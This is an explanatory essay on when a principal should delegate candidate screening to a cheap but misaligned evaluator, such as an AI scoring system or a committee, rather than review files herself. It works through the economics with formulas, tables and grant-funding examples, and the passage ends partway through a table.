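# Delegating screening to a cheap but misaligned evaluator, and when costly review by the principal is better

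## The choice between reviewing candidates and letting someone else screen them

Screening means picking a few good candidates from a large pool, such as applicants for a job, a degree or a research grant. The person choosing can read the files herself, which takes time, or hand the reading to someone cheaper, whose idea of a good candidate may differ from hers. Economists call this second option delegation, and AI systems that score a file for a few cents have made it far cheaper.

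For example, a research fellowship might have 1,000 applicants for 50 places. The director could read every file, but at an hour each that would take 25 full working weeks, and she needs time to run the fellowship. An AI system could score all 1,000 files overnight for almost nothing, using transcripts, publication lists and proposals to give each applicant a single number for academic strength. The director cares about academic strength, but she cares just as much about fit, meaning whether the applicant would do the kind of work the fellowship exists to fund, and the score doesn't measure that.

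The director is the *principal*, the person whose goals the selection should serve and who can review candidates at a cost. The *evaluator* is whoever screens in her place, which may be a committee, a hired agent or an AI system. The number for academic strength is a *proxy score*, a measurable quantity that correlates with what the principal wants but is not the same thing. The *review cost*, c, is what she gives up to examine each candidate, selected or not; here it is an hour of her time. The *cut-off* is the lowest score at which an applicant gets a place. In the model of PhD admissions in *Centralization vs Decentralization in Hiring and Admissions* (Fish, Sen and Ziani, 2025), the *committee* is an evaluator that has no review cost for the principal and selects on a proxy score alone. The *alignment weight*, α, is the weight the principal puts on the quality the committee ignores. The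 two agree fully at α = 0 and have nothing in common at α = 1. For the director, α is one half.

Research funders face the same choice on a larger scale. The European Union's postdoctoral fellowship scheme drew 21,627 applications in 2026, nearly 27% more than the year before, for about 1,600 places, according to Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions' *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2026 receives record number of 21,627 applications* (2026). Funders disagree about how much assessment to delegate to AI under this load. The European Research Council's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) forbids reviewers to ask an AI system to assess a proposal's merit, or even to summarize it so that they can avoid reading it in full. Britain's public research funder, UKRI, is exploring AI-assisted assessment, beginning with a trial that compares an AI system's assessments of past applications with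 the decisions people made. CRANE, a research network that UKRI supports, had already gone further by using an AI tool to reject half of the proposals in a cybersecurity call before any human saw them, as Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported. After a backlash, CRANE agreed to look at every application again, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). The backlash was against the lack of human review, which is a separate issue from whether the tool rejected the wrong proposals.

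A principal who delegates gives up some control to save time and often to gain information, because the evaluator can examine more candidates than she can or knows things about them that would take her weeks to learn. She also accepts the evaluator's choice even when her own standard would favor a different candidate. Delegation is worthwhile when the time and information are worth more to her than what she loses in those cases. Economists have a more formal theory of how much freedom to give an evaluator whose aims differ from the principal's.

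### Noise and misalignment

The AI system can fail the director in two ways, which an example with invented numbers helps to distinguish. Suppose that academic strength and fit each average 50 points across the pool, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 8, and that neither predicts the other. An applicant's value to the director is the average of the two. The AI system's score is academic strength plus a random error with a standard deviation of 6. If there are places for one applicant in twenty, the cut-off score is about 66.

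Two of the applicants are Ines and Tomas. Ines has an academic strength of 70 and a fit of 60, while Tomas has 62 and 68 respectively. Each is therefore worth 65 to the director, which puts both comfortably inside her own top 50. The AI system scores each of them 62, and both miss the cut-off.

Ines misses the cut-off because of *noise*, random error in a signal that is unrelated to the candidate's true qualities. The AI system misread a badly scanned transcript, which lowered her score by eight points. Tomas's score contains no random error. He misses the cut-off because of *misalignment*, the gap between what the evaluator selects for and what the principal values. This gap would remain even if there were no noise.

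A second reading helps Ines if its error is independent of the first reading's error. It will then most likely come out near 70, and the average of many such readings would settle there. If the AI system misreads her transcript the same way every time, more readings won't help. Rereading doesn't help Tomas even when the errors are independent, because his average would settle at 62. To find him, the director has to change what the score measures or read his file herself.

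Misalignment is familiar in grant review. Trattner and LaRosa (2026) point out in *AI exposes what grant review really measures* that the researchers who write convincing proposals are not always the ones who can carry out the work. A panel that scored the writing without error would still fund some of the wrong people.

### How far the selected fall short of their scores

Suppose an applicant scores 70, which is 20 points above the average. Scores vary partly because applicants differ in academic strength (a variance of 8² = 64) and partly because of error (a variance of 6² = 36). Real differences therefore account for 64% of the variation, and the best estimate of this applicant's academic strength is 50 + 0.64 × 20 = 62.8. The applicant is probably strong and probably also had some luck. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it happens with every noisy signal, including the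 director's own judgment. Fish and colleagues derive the same factor in their model, where it is the variance of the true quality divided by the variance of the noisy signal.

More generally, the expected value depends on ρ, the correlation between score and value. If all the quantities follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), a candidate whose score is z standard deviations above the mean has an expected value ρ × z standard deviations above the mean. In the example, ρ is 0.8 for academic strength, so a candidate who scores two standard deviations above the mean has an expected strength 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. The estimate doesn't shrink toward the mean when ρ = 1, but it shrinks more as ρ falls, until at ρ = 0 the score carries no information and the best estimate for every candidate is the average.

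The director needs this for a whole group, namely everyone above the cut-off. If z is now the cut-off, counted in standard deviations above the mean, then the scores above it average

H(z) = φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z))

standard deviations above the mean. Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and 1 − Φ(z) is the share of candidates beyond z. The function H is the *hazard rate* of the normal distribution. It is always larger than z, because most of the selected candidates clear the cut-off with something to spare, and it rises as the cut-off rises. Since every score shrinks by the same proportion, the group's average does too:

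mean value of the selected = μ + ρ × σ × H(z)

where μ and σ are the mean and the standard deviation of value in the whole pool. The table works this out for several degrees of selectivity. The last three columns are in standard deviations above the pool's average.

| Share selected | Cut-off z | Mean score, H(z) | Mean value if ρ = 0.8 | Mean value if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
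| 20% | 0.84 | 1.40 | 1.12 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 1.75 | 1.40 | 0.88 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 2.06 | 1.65 | 1.03 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 2.67 | 2.13 | 1.33 |

The fellowship takes the top 5% of applicants. Those 50 people have an average score of 70.6 and an average true academic strength of 63.2. If it took only the top 1%, the averages would be 76.7 and 67.1. Tighter selection would therefore find stronger applicants, but their scores would overstate their strength by an average of nearly ten points instead of about seven.

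Decision theorists call this overstatement the optimizer's curse, and it occurs whenever someone keeps the best-looking of many options. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyzes it in AI systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the ones that test well. Suppose a change does harm of size e, the test has noise with a standard deviation of e, and the system keeps the change only if the measured effect is positive. When such a change passes, its measured effect is too high by H(1)e, or about 1.53e, on average, so the harmful change looks like an improvement of about 0.5e.

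The formula for the mean value of the selected candidates contains a single ρ, the correlation between an evaluator's score and a candidate's value to the director. Both noise and misalignment lower it. Because of noise, the AI system's score has a correlation of only 0.8 with academic strength. Because of misalignment, academic strength has a correlation of only 0.71 with value to the director. The error is random, so the score's correlation with value is the product of the two, 0.57. A perfectly aligned but noisier evaluator with the same correlation of 0.57 would serve the director equally well. As long as the bell curves hold, she can therefore accept a more misaligned evaluator if it measures precisely enough. Averaging two independent readings of each file raises the correlation to 0.62 and averaging four raises it to 0.66, but misalignment keeps it from exceeding 0.71 however many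 readings she averages.

### Three yardsticks

Whether the director should read the files or leave them to the AI system depends on what she counts as better. One measure is *mean quality*, the average true value to the principal of the selected candidates, before costs. Suppose her reading is as noisy as the AI system's but covers fit as well as academic strength, so her assessments have a correlation of 0.8 with true value. If she read all 1,000 files, her 50 fellows would average 1.65 standard deviations above the pool, compared with 1.17 for the AI system's 50, so she should read the files herself if she is judging by mean quality.

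*Net utility* is mean quality minus the review cost per selected candidate. To fill one place from the top 5%, she has to read 20 files, including the 19 she turns down. If an hour of her time is worth 0.05 standard deviations of quality, the 20 hours cost 1.00 and leave her with a net utility of 0.65, well below the AI system's 1.17. If she read only 500 files, chosen at random, and took the best tenth, she would get 1.40 − 0.50 = 0.90, which is still below the AI system's. If her hour were worth only 0.02, reading everything would give her 1.25, and she would do better than the AI system. Mean quality and net utility can therefore give opposite answers about the same evaluator and the same applicants, depending on the review cost.

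The third yardstick is the *treatment of groups*, meaning whether equally good candidates from different groups have the same chance of a place. Suppose some applicants come from universities whose transcripts the director finds hard to interpret. They are as good as the rest, but her signal about them is noisier, so she learns less from an hour spent on one of their files. Fish and colleagues prove that a principal who maximises net utility, and who can fill her places from the group she understands better, will not open a single file from the other group, even when the difference in noise is small. That whole group is then shut out, whereas a committee that applied one cut-off to everybody would still admit some of its members.

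Leaving the choice to a committee does not guarantee fair treatment either. Fish and colleagues note that their conclusion may reverse if a group's test scores understate its true ability, for instance because its members cannot afford test preparation. Track records raise a similar problem. As AI-written prose makes proposals less informative, Trattner and LaRosa expect panels to rely more on preliminary data and evidence of past delivery, which partly reflect who had money before. They cite a 2018 study of Dutch research funding by Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt, who compared early-career applicants just above and just below the funding line, with nearly identical review scores. Over the following eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much further funding as the narrow losers, partly because the losers applied less often. The study did not find that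 the advantage came from better research done with the first grant.

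## What the principal gains by reviewing candidates herself

When an hour of her time was worth 0.05 standard deviations of quality, the fellowship director did better by reading 500 files (a net utility of 0.90) than by reading all 1,000 (0.65). She would have done best by reading about 400 (0.92). A principal can find the best number with the model of Fish and colleagues. Because she reviews the candidates herself, she has no misalignment to worry about, so the number depends only on the value of the time a review takes and on how much she learns from it about the differences between candidates.

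### What one review tells her

Each candidate in the model has two qualities, fit (f) and ability (s). Both follow a normal distribution, and neither predicts the other. The candidate's true value to the principal is

t = αf + (1 − α)s

where α is the alignment weight. The principal never observes f or s directly. If she pays the review cost c, she gets a reading of each quality, equal to the true figure plus a normally distributed error. Before she pays, all candidates look the same to her. An average candidate is worth zero, and so is an empty place.

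She can add up the two readings with the weights α and 1 − α to get a single noisy score for t. Let σ be the standard deviation of t across the pool and η the standard deviation of the error in the score. As with any noisy score, she should shrink it toward the average, here by the factor σ²/(σ² + η²). Her estimates of t then have a standard deviation of

ω = σ² / √(σ² + η²)

which is the same as ρσ, the correlation between score and value times the spread of value. The larger ω is, the more the files separate good candidates from bad ones.

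Fish and colleagues use numbers in one of their proofs that make a convenient example. Ability has a standard deviation of 2 and fit has a standard deviation of 1, each reading has an error with a standard deviation of 0.5, and α is one half. The variance of t is then 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.25, and the variance of the error in the score is 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.125. This gives ω = 1.25/√1.375, or about 1.07. (Shrinking each reading separately before adding them would be slightly more accurate, because fit varies less than ability and its reading deserves a larger discount. In this example the change would only raise ω from 1.066 to 1.068.)

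### When to stop reading

Suppose the principal has one place to fill and has just read the file of a candidate whose estimated value is r. She can take this candidate or pay c to read another file. The next candidate helps her only if the new estimate is above r, so the expected gain from one more review is the average amount by which an estimate exceeds r, counting every estimate below r as a gain of zero. This gain falls as r rises, because the next candidate is less likely to be better. She should keep reading while the gain is larger than c and stop once r reaches the cut-off, which is the value at which the gain equals c.

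For normally distributed estimates the gain has a simple form. If the cut-off is x standard deviations above the average, so that r = ωx, the condition is

ω[φ(x) − x(1 − Φ(x))] = c

where φ and Φ have the same meaning as before. The left side falls steadily as x rises, so only one x satisfies the equation, though it takes a computer or a table to find it. Theorem 3.1 in the February 2025 version of the paper, which Fish and colleagues revised in January 2026, establishes this cut-off as the best one.

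The number of reviews follows directly. Each file has a probability of 1 − Φ(x) of clearing the cut-off, so she needs 1/(1 − Φ(x)) reviews on average to fill a place. The candidates she selects have a mean quality of ωH(x), where H is the hazard rate, φ(x)/(1 − Φ(x)). Her net utility is therefore

ωH(x) − c/(1 − Φ(x))

Dividing the cut-off equation by 1 − Φ(x) shows that the second term, the principal's spending per place, equals ω(H(x) − x). Subtracting it leaves ωx, so her net utility from the search equals the value of the worst candidate she would accept. This is because, at the cut-off, she is indifferent between accepting the candidate and starting again.

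In the example, if a review costs 0.30, the equation gives x = 0.26 and she reads about 2.5 files per place. Her hires have a mean quality of 1.04, but reviewing costs her 0.76 per hire, which leaves a net utility of 0.28. If a review costs 0.05, x rises to 1.29 and she reads about 10 files per place. Mean quality is then 1.87, which is 80% higher, and net utility is 1.37, almost five times as high.

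The next table shows what happens if she reads some other number of files per place and takes the best of them.

| Reviews per place | Mean quality | Net utility if c = 0.30 | Net utility if c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2.5 | 1.03 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 1.49 | −0.01 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 1.87 | −1.13 | 1.37 |
| 20 | 2.20 | −3.80 | 1.20 |
| 50 | 2.58 | −12.42 | 0.08 |

Mean quality rises more slowly with each file the principal reads, while the total cost grows in proportion to the number of files. If she considered only mean quality, she would never stop reading. When the cost per file is low, she can misjudge the optimal number by a lot and lose little. At a cost of 0.05, reading twice that number lowers her net utility by only 0.17. When the cost per file is high, the same mistake makes the search worse than leaving the place empty.

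These are averages, and a search for a single hire can differ widely from them. At a cost of 0.05, she has a 35% chance of needing more than ten reviews to find someone above the cut-off and a 12% chance of needing more than twenty. She should not lower her standards after a long run of weak files, because she can't recover the money she has spent and the next file is as promising as the first was. For a large intake such as the director's 50 fellows, good and bad luck mostly average out.

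### The reservation value

Economists call the cut-off ωx a *reservation value*, the value at which a searcher is indifferent between accepting what she has and paying to look further. The idea is much older than the admissions model. Martin Weitzman gave the general solution in "Optimal search for the best alternative" (1979), which work on hired searchers such as *The When and How of Delegated Search* still cites. In Weitzman's problem, a searcher faces several closed boxes, each of which costs something to open and contains a prize of unknown value. She can keep only one prize. The boxes may differ in cost and in the prizes they are likely to contain.

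Weitzman proved that the principal can search optimally by working out a reservation value for each box on its own, using the same comparison between expected gain and cost, without considering the other boxes or what she has already found. She opens the boxes in order, starting with the highest reservation value, and stops as soon as the best prize she has found is worth more than the reservation value of every box still closed. When there are infinitely many identical boxes, this becomes the rule above, which is to open boxes until one contains a prize above the common reservation value.

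In *Delegated Pandora's Box*, Bechtel, Dughmi and Patel (2022) apply the same framework to hiring. Each box is a job candidate, and opening it means holding an interview, which costs money. A firm that does its own interviewing faces what they call a generalized Pandora's box, which can include constraints on which candidates the firm selects.

Under Weitzman's rule, the order in which to open boxes depends on how good a prize might be, so a box with a lower average can deserve to come first. Suppose, as in the example, that a review costs 0.30 and an ordinary candidate has a reservation value of 0.28. Another candidate comes from an unfamiliar field, where people are worth 0.5 less on average but a review would reveal much larger differences between them, with an ω of 2. This candidate has a reservation value of 0.84, so the principal should read that file first. She keeps the whole benefit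 if the file is excellent, and loses only the cost of reading it if she rejects the candidate. The rule also explains why she never opens the files of a group she understands less well, since their reservation value is lower.

The principal does no better by reviewing candidates than by choosing one at random if c is at least ω/√(2π), or about 0.4ω. This is the expected gain from a review when the cut-off falls to the pool average, where x is zero. The limit is 0.43 in the example. For the director, whose ω is 0.8 standard deviations of value, it is 0.32, more than six times the value of an hour of her time. At the limit she would accept half of the candidates she reviews, so a principal for whom review is worthwhile reads more than two files per place on average.

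### Cheaper reviews and a more varied pool

Fish and colleagues prove that the principal becomes less selective when reviews cost more and more selective when talent is more widely spread. A small increase in the review cost c reduces her net utility by that increase times the number of reviews per place. At a cost of 0.05, she makes 10 reviews per place, so an extra 0.01 lowers her net utility by about 0.10. At a cost of 0.30, she makes 2.5, and the same increase lowers it by only 0.025. Anything that saves her time is therefore worth most when she already reviews many candidates. If a better filing system brought the cost down from 0.05 to 0.005, she would review about 75 candidates per place and her net utility would rise from 1.37 to 2.36.

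As reviews become more expensive, the principal makes fewer of them, but her total spending still rises. She spends 0.37 per place when a review costs 0.005, 0.50 when it costs 0.05 and 0.76 when it costs 0.30. So a department that spends a large part of its budget on selection may just have expensive reviews, and may not be choosing carefully.

More variety in the pool helps her for the same reason that opening the riskier box first does. If ω rises slightly, net utility rises by H(x) times the increase, so a very selective principal gains the most. The alignment weight matters even without a committee, because it determines how much t varies. In the example, with a review cost of 0.05, a principal who cared only about ability would have an ω of 1.94 and a net utility of 3.02. One who cared only about fit would have an ω of 0.89 and a net utility of 1.07. The worst case is a weight of 0.8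 on fit, where ω is about 0.81 and net utility about 0.94. When someone wants two unrelated qualities, a candidate who is outstanding in one is usually ordinary in the other, so total value varies less across candidates. The director's own search is so unrewarding partly because she wants academic strength and fit in equal measure.

### Why a noisier signal can raise the cut-off score

More noise always makes the principal worse off. It lowers ω, which lowers the reservation value, the number of reviews worth making and the mean quality of the people she selects. But the score she requires rises at first as noise increases.

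This is because she applies her standard to the estimate she gets after shrinking the score. With more noise she shrinks the score more, so a candidate needs a higher score to have the same expected value. But more noise also makes further search less useful, so she accepts a lower expected value. The next table varies only the error in the score, keeping the spread of talent from the example (σ = 1.12) and a review cost of 0.05.

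| Standard deviation of the error | Lowest score she accepts | Expected value at that score | Reviews per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 10.5 |
| 0.35 | 1.51 | 1.37 | 10.1 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 0.97 | 8.2 |
| 2 | 2.18 | 0.52 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 2.53 | 0.18 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 2.20 | 0.07 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 1.31 | 0.03 | 2.3 |

The required score rises with the standard deviation of the error until that reaches about 4, then falls. In general, the turning point comes where H(x) = 2x, at x ≈ 0.61. At that point the principal accepts about 27% of the people she reads, and finding them uses up half of their mean quality. To an outsider who sees only the required scores, a department that raises its minimum interview score from 1.5 to 2.5 seems to have become more demanding, but it may just have worse interviews and be accepting weaker people.

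A principal can often choose how noisy her reading is, because she decides how long to spend on each file. Suppose the variance of the director's error is inversely proportional to her reading time. Reading each file for two hours would reduce her net utility from 0.92 to 0.74, since the extra accuracy isn't worth the candidates she no longer has time to see. Half an hour per file would raise it to 0.96, and she would read about 620 files and still save nearly 90 hours. A quarter of an hour per file would lower it to 0.89. The best time per file depends on how quickly her errors shrink as she reads, and a director who needs twenty minutes to understand a proposal's topic couldn't skim in this way.

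### What the model assumes

The calculation assumes a pool so large that there is always another candidate to read. This does no harm for the director, who wants to read 400 files and has 1,000, but it matters more when the review cost is low. The European Union's postdoctoral scheme had about 13.5 applications per place in 2026, and a principal with the ω of the example would want to read more than 13.5 per place if the review cost were below about 0.035. She would then run out of candidates and have to take the best of those available. A small pool also hurts a principal with a single vacancy. With ten candidates and a review cost of 0.05, she should still stop at the first one above 1.37, but 35% of the time nobody is that good and she has to go back to the best of the ten. Her net utility falls from 1.37 to 1.24.

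The principal also has to know the distribution of talent (its average and spread) before she starts. She may know it fairly well if she hires for the same job every year, but for a new kind of job she has to learn it from the files. A run of weak candidates could then mean that she has been unlucky and should keep her standard, or that the pool is worse than she thought and she should lower it. The fixed cut-off is no longer the best rule in this case, because she learns from each file about the ones she has not opened.

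The bell curves also matter because they guarantee that a higher score always means a higher expected value, which justifies taking everyone above a certain score. An LSE blog post on screening points out that cut-offs are the best strategy when there is no noise but can perform rather poorly even when the noise is completely unbiased. Suppose that candidates' true values are spread evenly between 60 and 70, and that the scoring process adds or subtracts 20 points at random. If the principal takes the top half by score, she gets exactly the candidates who had points added, and their average value is 65, the same as the pool's. Yet she could pick the best candidates perfectly if she knew how the errors worked and dropped the cut-off, because a candidate who scores 50 must be worth 70 and one who scores 80 must be worth 60. Real errors are rarely this strange, but a milder version of the problem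 can occur when a few scores are wildly wrong, for instance because of a data entry mistake, since those scores are the most likely to end up at the very top.

Setting the value of a vacancy to zero, the same as an average candidate, is mostly for convenience. If every candidate were worth 0.5 more, the reservation value would rise by 0.5 and the number of reviews would stay the same. The assumption matters when an average hire is worse than a vacancy. If the difference were 0.5, a principal with a review cost of 0.30 would have an expected net utility of 0.28 − 0.50 = −0.22, and she should not start the search. With a review cost of 0.05, her expected net utility would still be 0.87.

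The most doubtful assumption is that the principal judges her own signal correctly. Suppose the director takes her impression of a file to be the truth about the applicant. Her scores have a standard deviation of 1.25, compared with 1 for true value, and she treats all of that variation as real. She will then read about 575 files instead of 400, and her fellows will be worth 0.88 to her after costs instead of 0.92. That loss is small, but she will believe that she is getting 1.70. The AI system's 50 fellows would be worth 1.17 to her at almost no cost, so she would delegate the screening if she judged her own reading accurately. Her overconfidence leads her to keep doing it herself.

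## When a free committee that uses a proxy score does better

The AI system serves the director better than her own reading because it can score every applicant for free, although it gets less information about each one. The committee in the model of Fish and colleagues has the same advantage. The review cost and the committee's selectivity mainly determine how much misalignment this advantage can outweigh.

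### How good the committee's choices are

The committee sees only an ability score, s̃, which is a candidate's true ability s plus a random error. It selects everyone who scores above a cut-off τ₁. True ability has standard deviation σ_s, and the score has standard deviation σ_s̃.

Given the score, the best estimate of a candidate's ability is (σ_s²/σ_s̃²)s̃, by the same shrinkage as before. The score contains no information about fit, so the best estimate of fit stays at the pool average, which is zero. The principal gives ability the weight 1 − α, so a candidate with the score s̃ has an expected value to her of (1 − α)(σ_s²/σ_s̃²)s̃. The scores above the cut-off average σ_s̃H(τ₁/σ_s̃), where H is again the hazard rate. Putting these together gives

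mean quality of the committee's choices = (1 − α) × (σ_s²/σ_s̃) × H(τ₁/σ_s̃)

This is also the principal's net utility, since the committee costs her nothing.

The formula is easier to interpret after a small rearrangement. If σ is the standard deviation of value, as before, the correlation between the committee's score and a candidate's value is

ρ = [(1 − α)σ_s/σ] × [σ_s/σ_s̃]

and mean quality becomes ρ × σ × H(τ₁/σ_s̃), the same formula as for the director's AI system. Misalignment lowers the first bracket and noise lowers the second, so for a committee that accepts a given share of candidates, both do their harm only through ρ.

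In the running example, where ability varies twice as much as fit and α is one half, the brackets are 0.89 and 0.97, and ρ is 0.87. The principal's own reading correlates with value at 0.95. The committee does nearly as well even though it ignores fit, to which she gives half the weight, because candidates in this pool differ in value mostly because they differ in ability. The director's AI system does worse at the same α, with a first bracket of only 0.71, because academic strength and fit vary equally among her applicants. The alignment weight is therefore a poor guide to the harm from misalignment unless one also knows how much each quality varies.

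The two brackets also show which defect is more worth fixing. Suppose the committee accepts the top 17% of candidates, which gives a mean quality of 1.46. Removing all the noise from its score would raise the mean to 1.50. If the committee instead measured fit as well, with the same error as for ability, and used the principal's weights, the mean would rise to 1.60. If the ability test were much noisier, improving the test would help more.

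### Dividing the places between them

A principal with many places could fill some herself and leave the rest to the committee. Fish and colleagues show that this never maximizes mean quality unless the two methods are equally good. Each place adds the mean quality of the method that fills it to the total, so moving one place from the worse method to the better one always raises the total by the same amount, and she should move them all. The argument also works for net utility, since each place she fills takes her the same number of reviews on average.

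This depends on the pool being so large that the last place is as easy to fill as the first. A pool of 1,000 applicants for 50 places isn't quite that large. The director's AI system takes the highest scores first, so it would fill its first 25 places with people worth 1.32 on average and the next 25 with people worth 1.01. Suppose an hour of her time were worth 0.03 standard deviations of quality. Filling all the places herself would give her a net utility of 1.11 per place, and leaving them all to the AI system would give her 1.17. If it filled 25 and she filled the other 25 from the remaining applicants, she would get about 1.18. Dividing the places is better than either extreme, but she would lose almost nothing by leaving them all to the AI system.

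### The break-even review cost

When the principal reviews candidates herself, her net utility is ωx, where ω is the standard deviation of her estimates and x is her cut-off in those units. She should therefore do the reviewing if ωx is greater than the committee's mean quality. Let q be the committee's mean quality divided by ω, so that the condition becomes x > q. Since x falls steadily as reviews become more expensive, there is a single cost at which it equals q, and own review is better only if

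c < ω[φ(q) − q(1 − Φ(q))]

Fish and colleagues do not state this rule, but it follows from their formulas for the two methods. The right side is the expected gain from looking at one more candidate when the principal already has something worth as much as the committee's average choice. If that gain is less than the cost of the look, a whole search isn't worth its cost either.

A committee with a cut-off of 1 selects candidates with a mean quality of 1.10, and the break-even review cost is about 0.084. Raising the cut-off to 2 increases mean quality to 1.46 and halves the break-even cost to about 0.042. If a review costs 0.05, the principal gets a net utility of 1.37 from her own search, so she does better to review candidates herself when the cut-off is 1 and to delegate when it is 2.

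At a review cost of 0.05, she would still choose better people than the stricter committee does, with a mean quality of 1.87 compared with 1.46. But reviewing costs her 0.50 per place, which is more than the 0.41 gain in quality. Her own review is therefore better by mean quality but worse by net utility. The next table gives the highest review cost at which her own review is better by each measure.

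| Committee's cut-off | Share it accepts | Its mean quality | Own review has higher net utility if c is below | Own review has higher mean quality if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 1.10 | 0.084 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 17% | 1.46 | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 7% | 1.84 | 0.018 | 0.054 |
| 4 | 3% | 2.25 | 0.007 | 0.019 |

The values in the last column are about three times those in the column before it, so the two measures disagree over a wide range of costs. In that range, someone who judges a department only by the people it hires will conclude that it should keep doing its own reviewing, while someone who also counts the cost of reviewing may conclude the opposite. Above the costs in the last column, the committee is better by both measures, because reviewing is so expensive that the principal settles for weaker candidates than the committee picks.

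The table also shows how much the committee's performance depends on its selectivity. With an unlimited pool and no costs, the committee could raise its cut-off until it outdid any principal who pays for her reviews, provided its score had some correlation with value. Real committees have a limited pool and a fixed number of places. The European Union's postdoctoral scheme, with 13.5 applications per place, accepts about 7%, which corresponds to a cut-off of 3. According to the table, a principal with the numbers of the example should then review applications herself if c is below 0.018. But at that cost she would want to read about 24 applications per place, and the small pool that limits the committee's selectivity also limits her to 13.5. Reading all of them would raise mean quality from 1.84 to 2.02, which is worthwhile only if a review costs less than about 0.013.

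For the director, the break-even cost is about 0.026 standard deviations of quality, at which point she would read about 690 files. Her hour is worth 0.05, almost twice as much, so a rough estimate is enough for her to decide to delegate. The AI system's correlation with value could fall from 0.57 to about 0.44 before she would do better by reading the files herself. She doesn't need to know the correlation exactly either, because mean quality is proportional to it. If she thinks 0.47 and 0.67 are equally likely, she can expect the same mean quality as if she were sure of 0.57. If the AI system charged a fee, she would subtract the fee per place from its mean quality before making the comparison.

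### Why closer alignment does not always favor the committee

Fish and colleagues prove with a counterexample that closer alignment between the committee and the principal does not always strengthen the case for delegating. The running example shows the same effect when the committee's cut-off is 2 and a review costs 0.05.

| Alignment weight α | Committee's mean quality | Net utility of own review | Better choice |
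|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full alignment) | 2.91 | 3.02 | own review |
| 0.3 | 2.04 | 1.95 | committee |
| 0.5 | 1.46 | 1.37 | committee |
| 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.94 | own review |
| 1 (no alignment) | 0.00 | 1.07 | own review |

The committee is the better choice when α is between about 0.13 and 0.61. As α falls from 1, alignment improves, which at first favors the committee. But a principal who wants exactly what the committee measures should do the review herself.

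At full alignment, the principal reads about 17 files per place and takes the top 6%, whose mean ability is 3.85. The committee takes the top 17%, whose mean ability is 2.91. Suppose the principal starts to care slightly about fit and moves 10% of the weight from ability to fit. This takes about 0.39 off the value of each person she would have selected but only 0.29 off the value of each person the committee would, because her selections had more ability. Her review costs stay much the same, and the weight on fit gives her very little back, since people who stand out for ability are usually ordinary in fit. As a result, her search loses value faster than the committee's. Being able to look for fit becomes a real advantage only when fit matters a good deal, and by then the committee's choices are losing value with no gain in fit to offset the loss.

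The effect occurs only if the committee is less selective than a fully aligned principal would be. With a cut-off above about 3.2 in this example, the committee would already be choosing from a narrower group than hers, and closer alignment would always favor it. The spread of fit also matters. If fit varied as much as ability, with a standard deviation of 2, own review would be better at every α. Its lead would shrink from 0.11 at full alignment to 0.02 at α = 0.17 and then grow. The review cost must also lie in a narrow range. Below about 0.041, she should review candidates herself whatever the weight. Above about 0.057, she should switch only once as α rises, from the committee to own review.

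In the model, α describes the principal's goals, so changing α leaves the committee the same but replaces the principal with one whose own search is worth a different amount. The result therefore doesn't show that making an evaluator better aligned can weaken the case for using it. It is useful for comparing different principals, such as two university departments that share an admissions office. The department that agrees more closely with the office may be the one that should do its own admissions.

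When the principal's goals stay fixed and the committee's score moves closer to them, delegation always becomes more attractive, because the score correlates more strongly with value while her own search stays the same. If the committee in the example gave fit a quarter of the weight in its score and still accepted 17% of candidates, the mean quality of those it accepted would rise from 1.46 to 1.55.

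### A group that is harder to assess

Suppose the pool contains two groups, A and B, with the same distribution of ability and fit. They differ only in that signals about group B are noisier. The principal can tell which group a candidate belongs to before she opens the file.

Suppose each of the principal's readings has an error of 0.5 for group A and 0.6 for group B, and each review lowers her utility by 0.05. Filling a place from group A then gives her a net utility of 1.37, and filling it from group B gives her 1.33. The choice between groups is all-or-nothing, like the choice between methods, so she fills every place from group A. Fish and colleagues use this reasoning to show that an unconstrained principal entirely ignores the group that is harder to evaluate. In this example, she excludes half of the talent in the pool for a gain of less than 3%. Requiring her to fill half of her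 places from group B would lower her utility by about 0.02 per place. If the error for group B were 2, a place filled from that group would give her 0.75, and the same rule would lower her utility by 0.31 per place.

Group B's complete exclusion depends on the assumption that group A never runs out of candidates. If group A is limited, the principal still starts with its files under Weitzman's rule, but she goes on to group B if she has opened them all and the best candidate so far is worth less than group B's reservation value. With a single vacancy and an error of 0.6 for group B, she opens at least one of group B's files about 33% of the time if group A has ten candidates, 11% if it has 20, and 0.4% if it has 50. If the error for group B is 2, she reaches its files only 6% of the time with ten candidates in group A. The principal also reaches group B when she has many places to fill. If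 300 people from group A apply for 50 places, only about 30 of them will clear her cut-off of 1.37, and she will look for most of the remaining 20 or so in group B.

In a realistic pool, then, members of group B are considered last, which is better than being shut out. How often they are considered depends on how many people are ahead of them, and a popular employer or university with many applicants from group A may come close to shutting them out.

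Fish and colleagues remark in the conclusion of their first version that a committee with one cut-off for everybody would admit the noisier group at a lower rate. The opposite is true for a selective committee that uses raw scores. Extra noise spreads out a group's scores, which pushes more of them above any cut-off that is higher than the average. Suppose ability has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 in both groups, the cut-off is 2, and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for group A and 2 for group B. About 24% of group B then pass, compared with 17% of group A. Those who pass have a mean ability of only 1.83 in group B, compared with 2.91 in group A, because more of those in group B passed by luck.

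The remark would be correct if the committee accepted most applicants, with a cut-off below the average. It would also be correct if the committee first shrank each score by the right amount for the candidate's group and then applied one cut-off to the resulting estimates of ability. The next table compares the two rules for the same total number of places, assuming equal-sized groups.

| | Group A, same score for all | Group B, same score for all | Group A, same estimate for all | Group B, same estimate for all |
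|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score accepted | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.46 | 2.74 |
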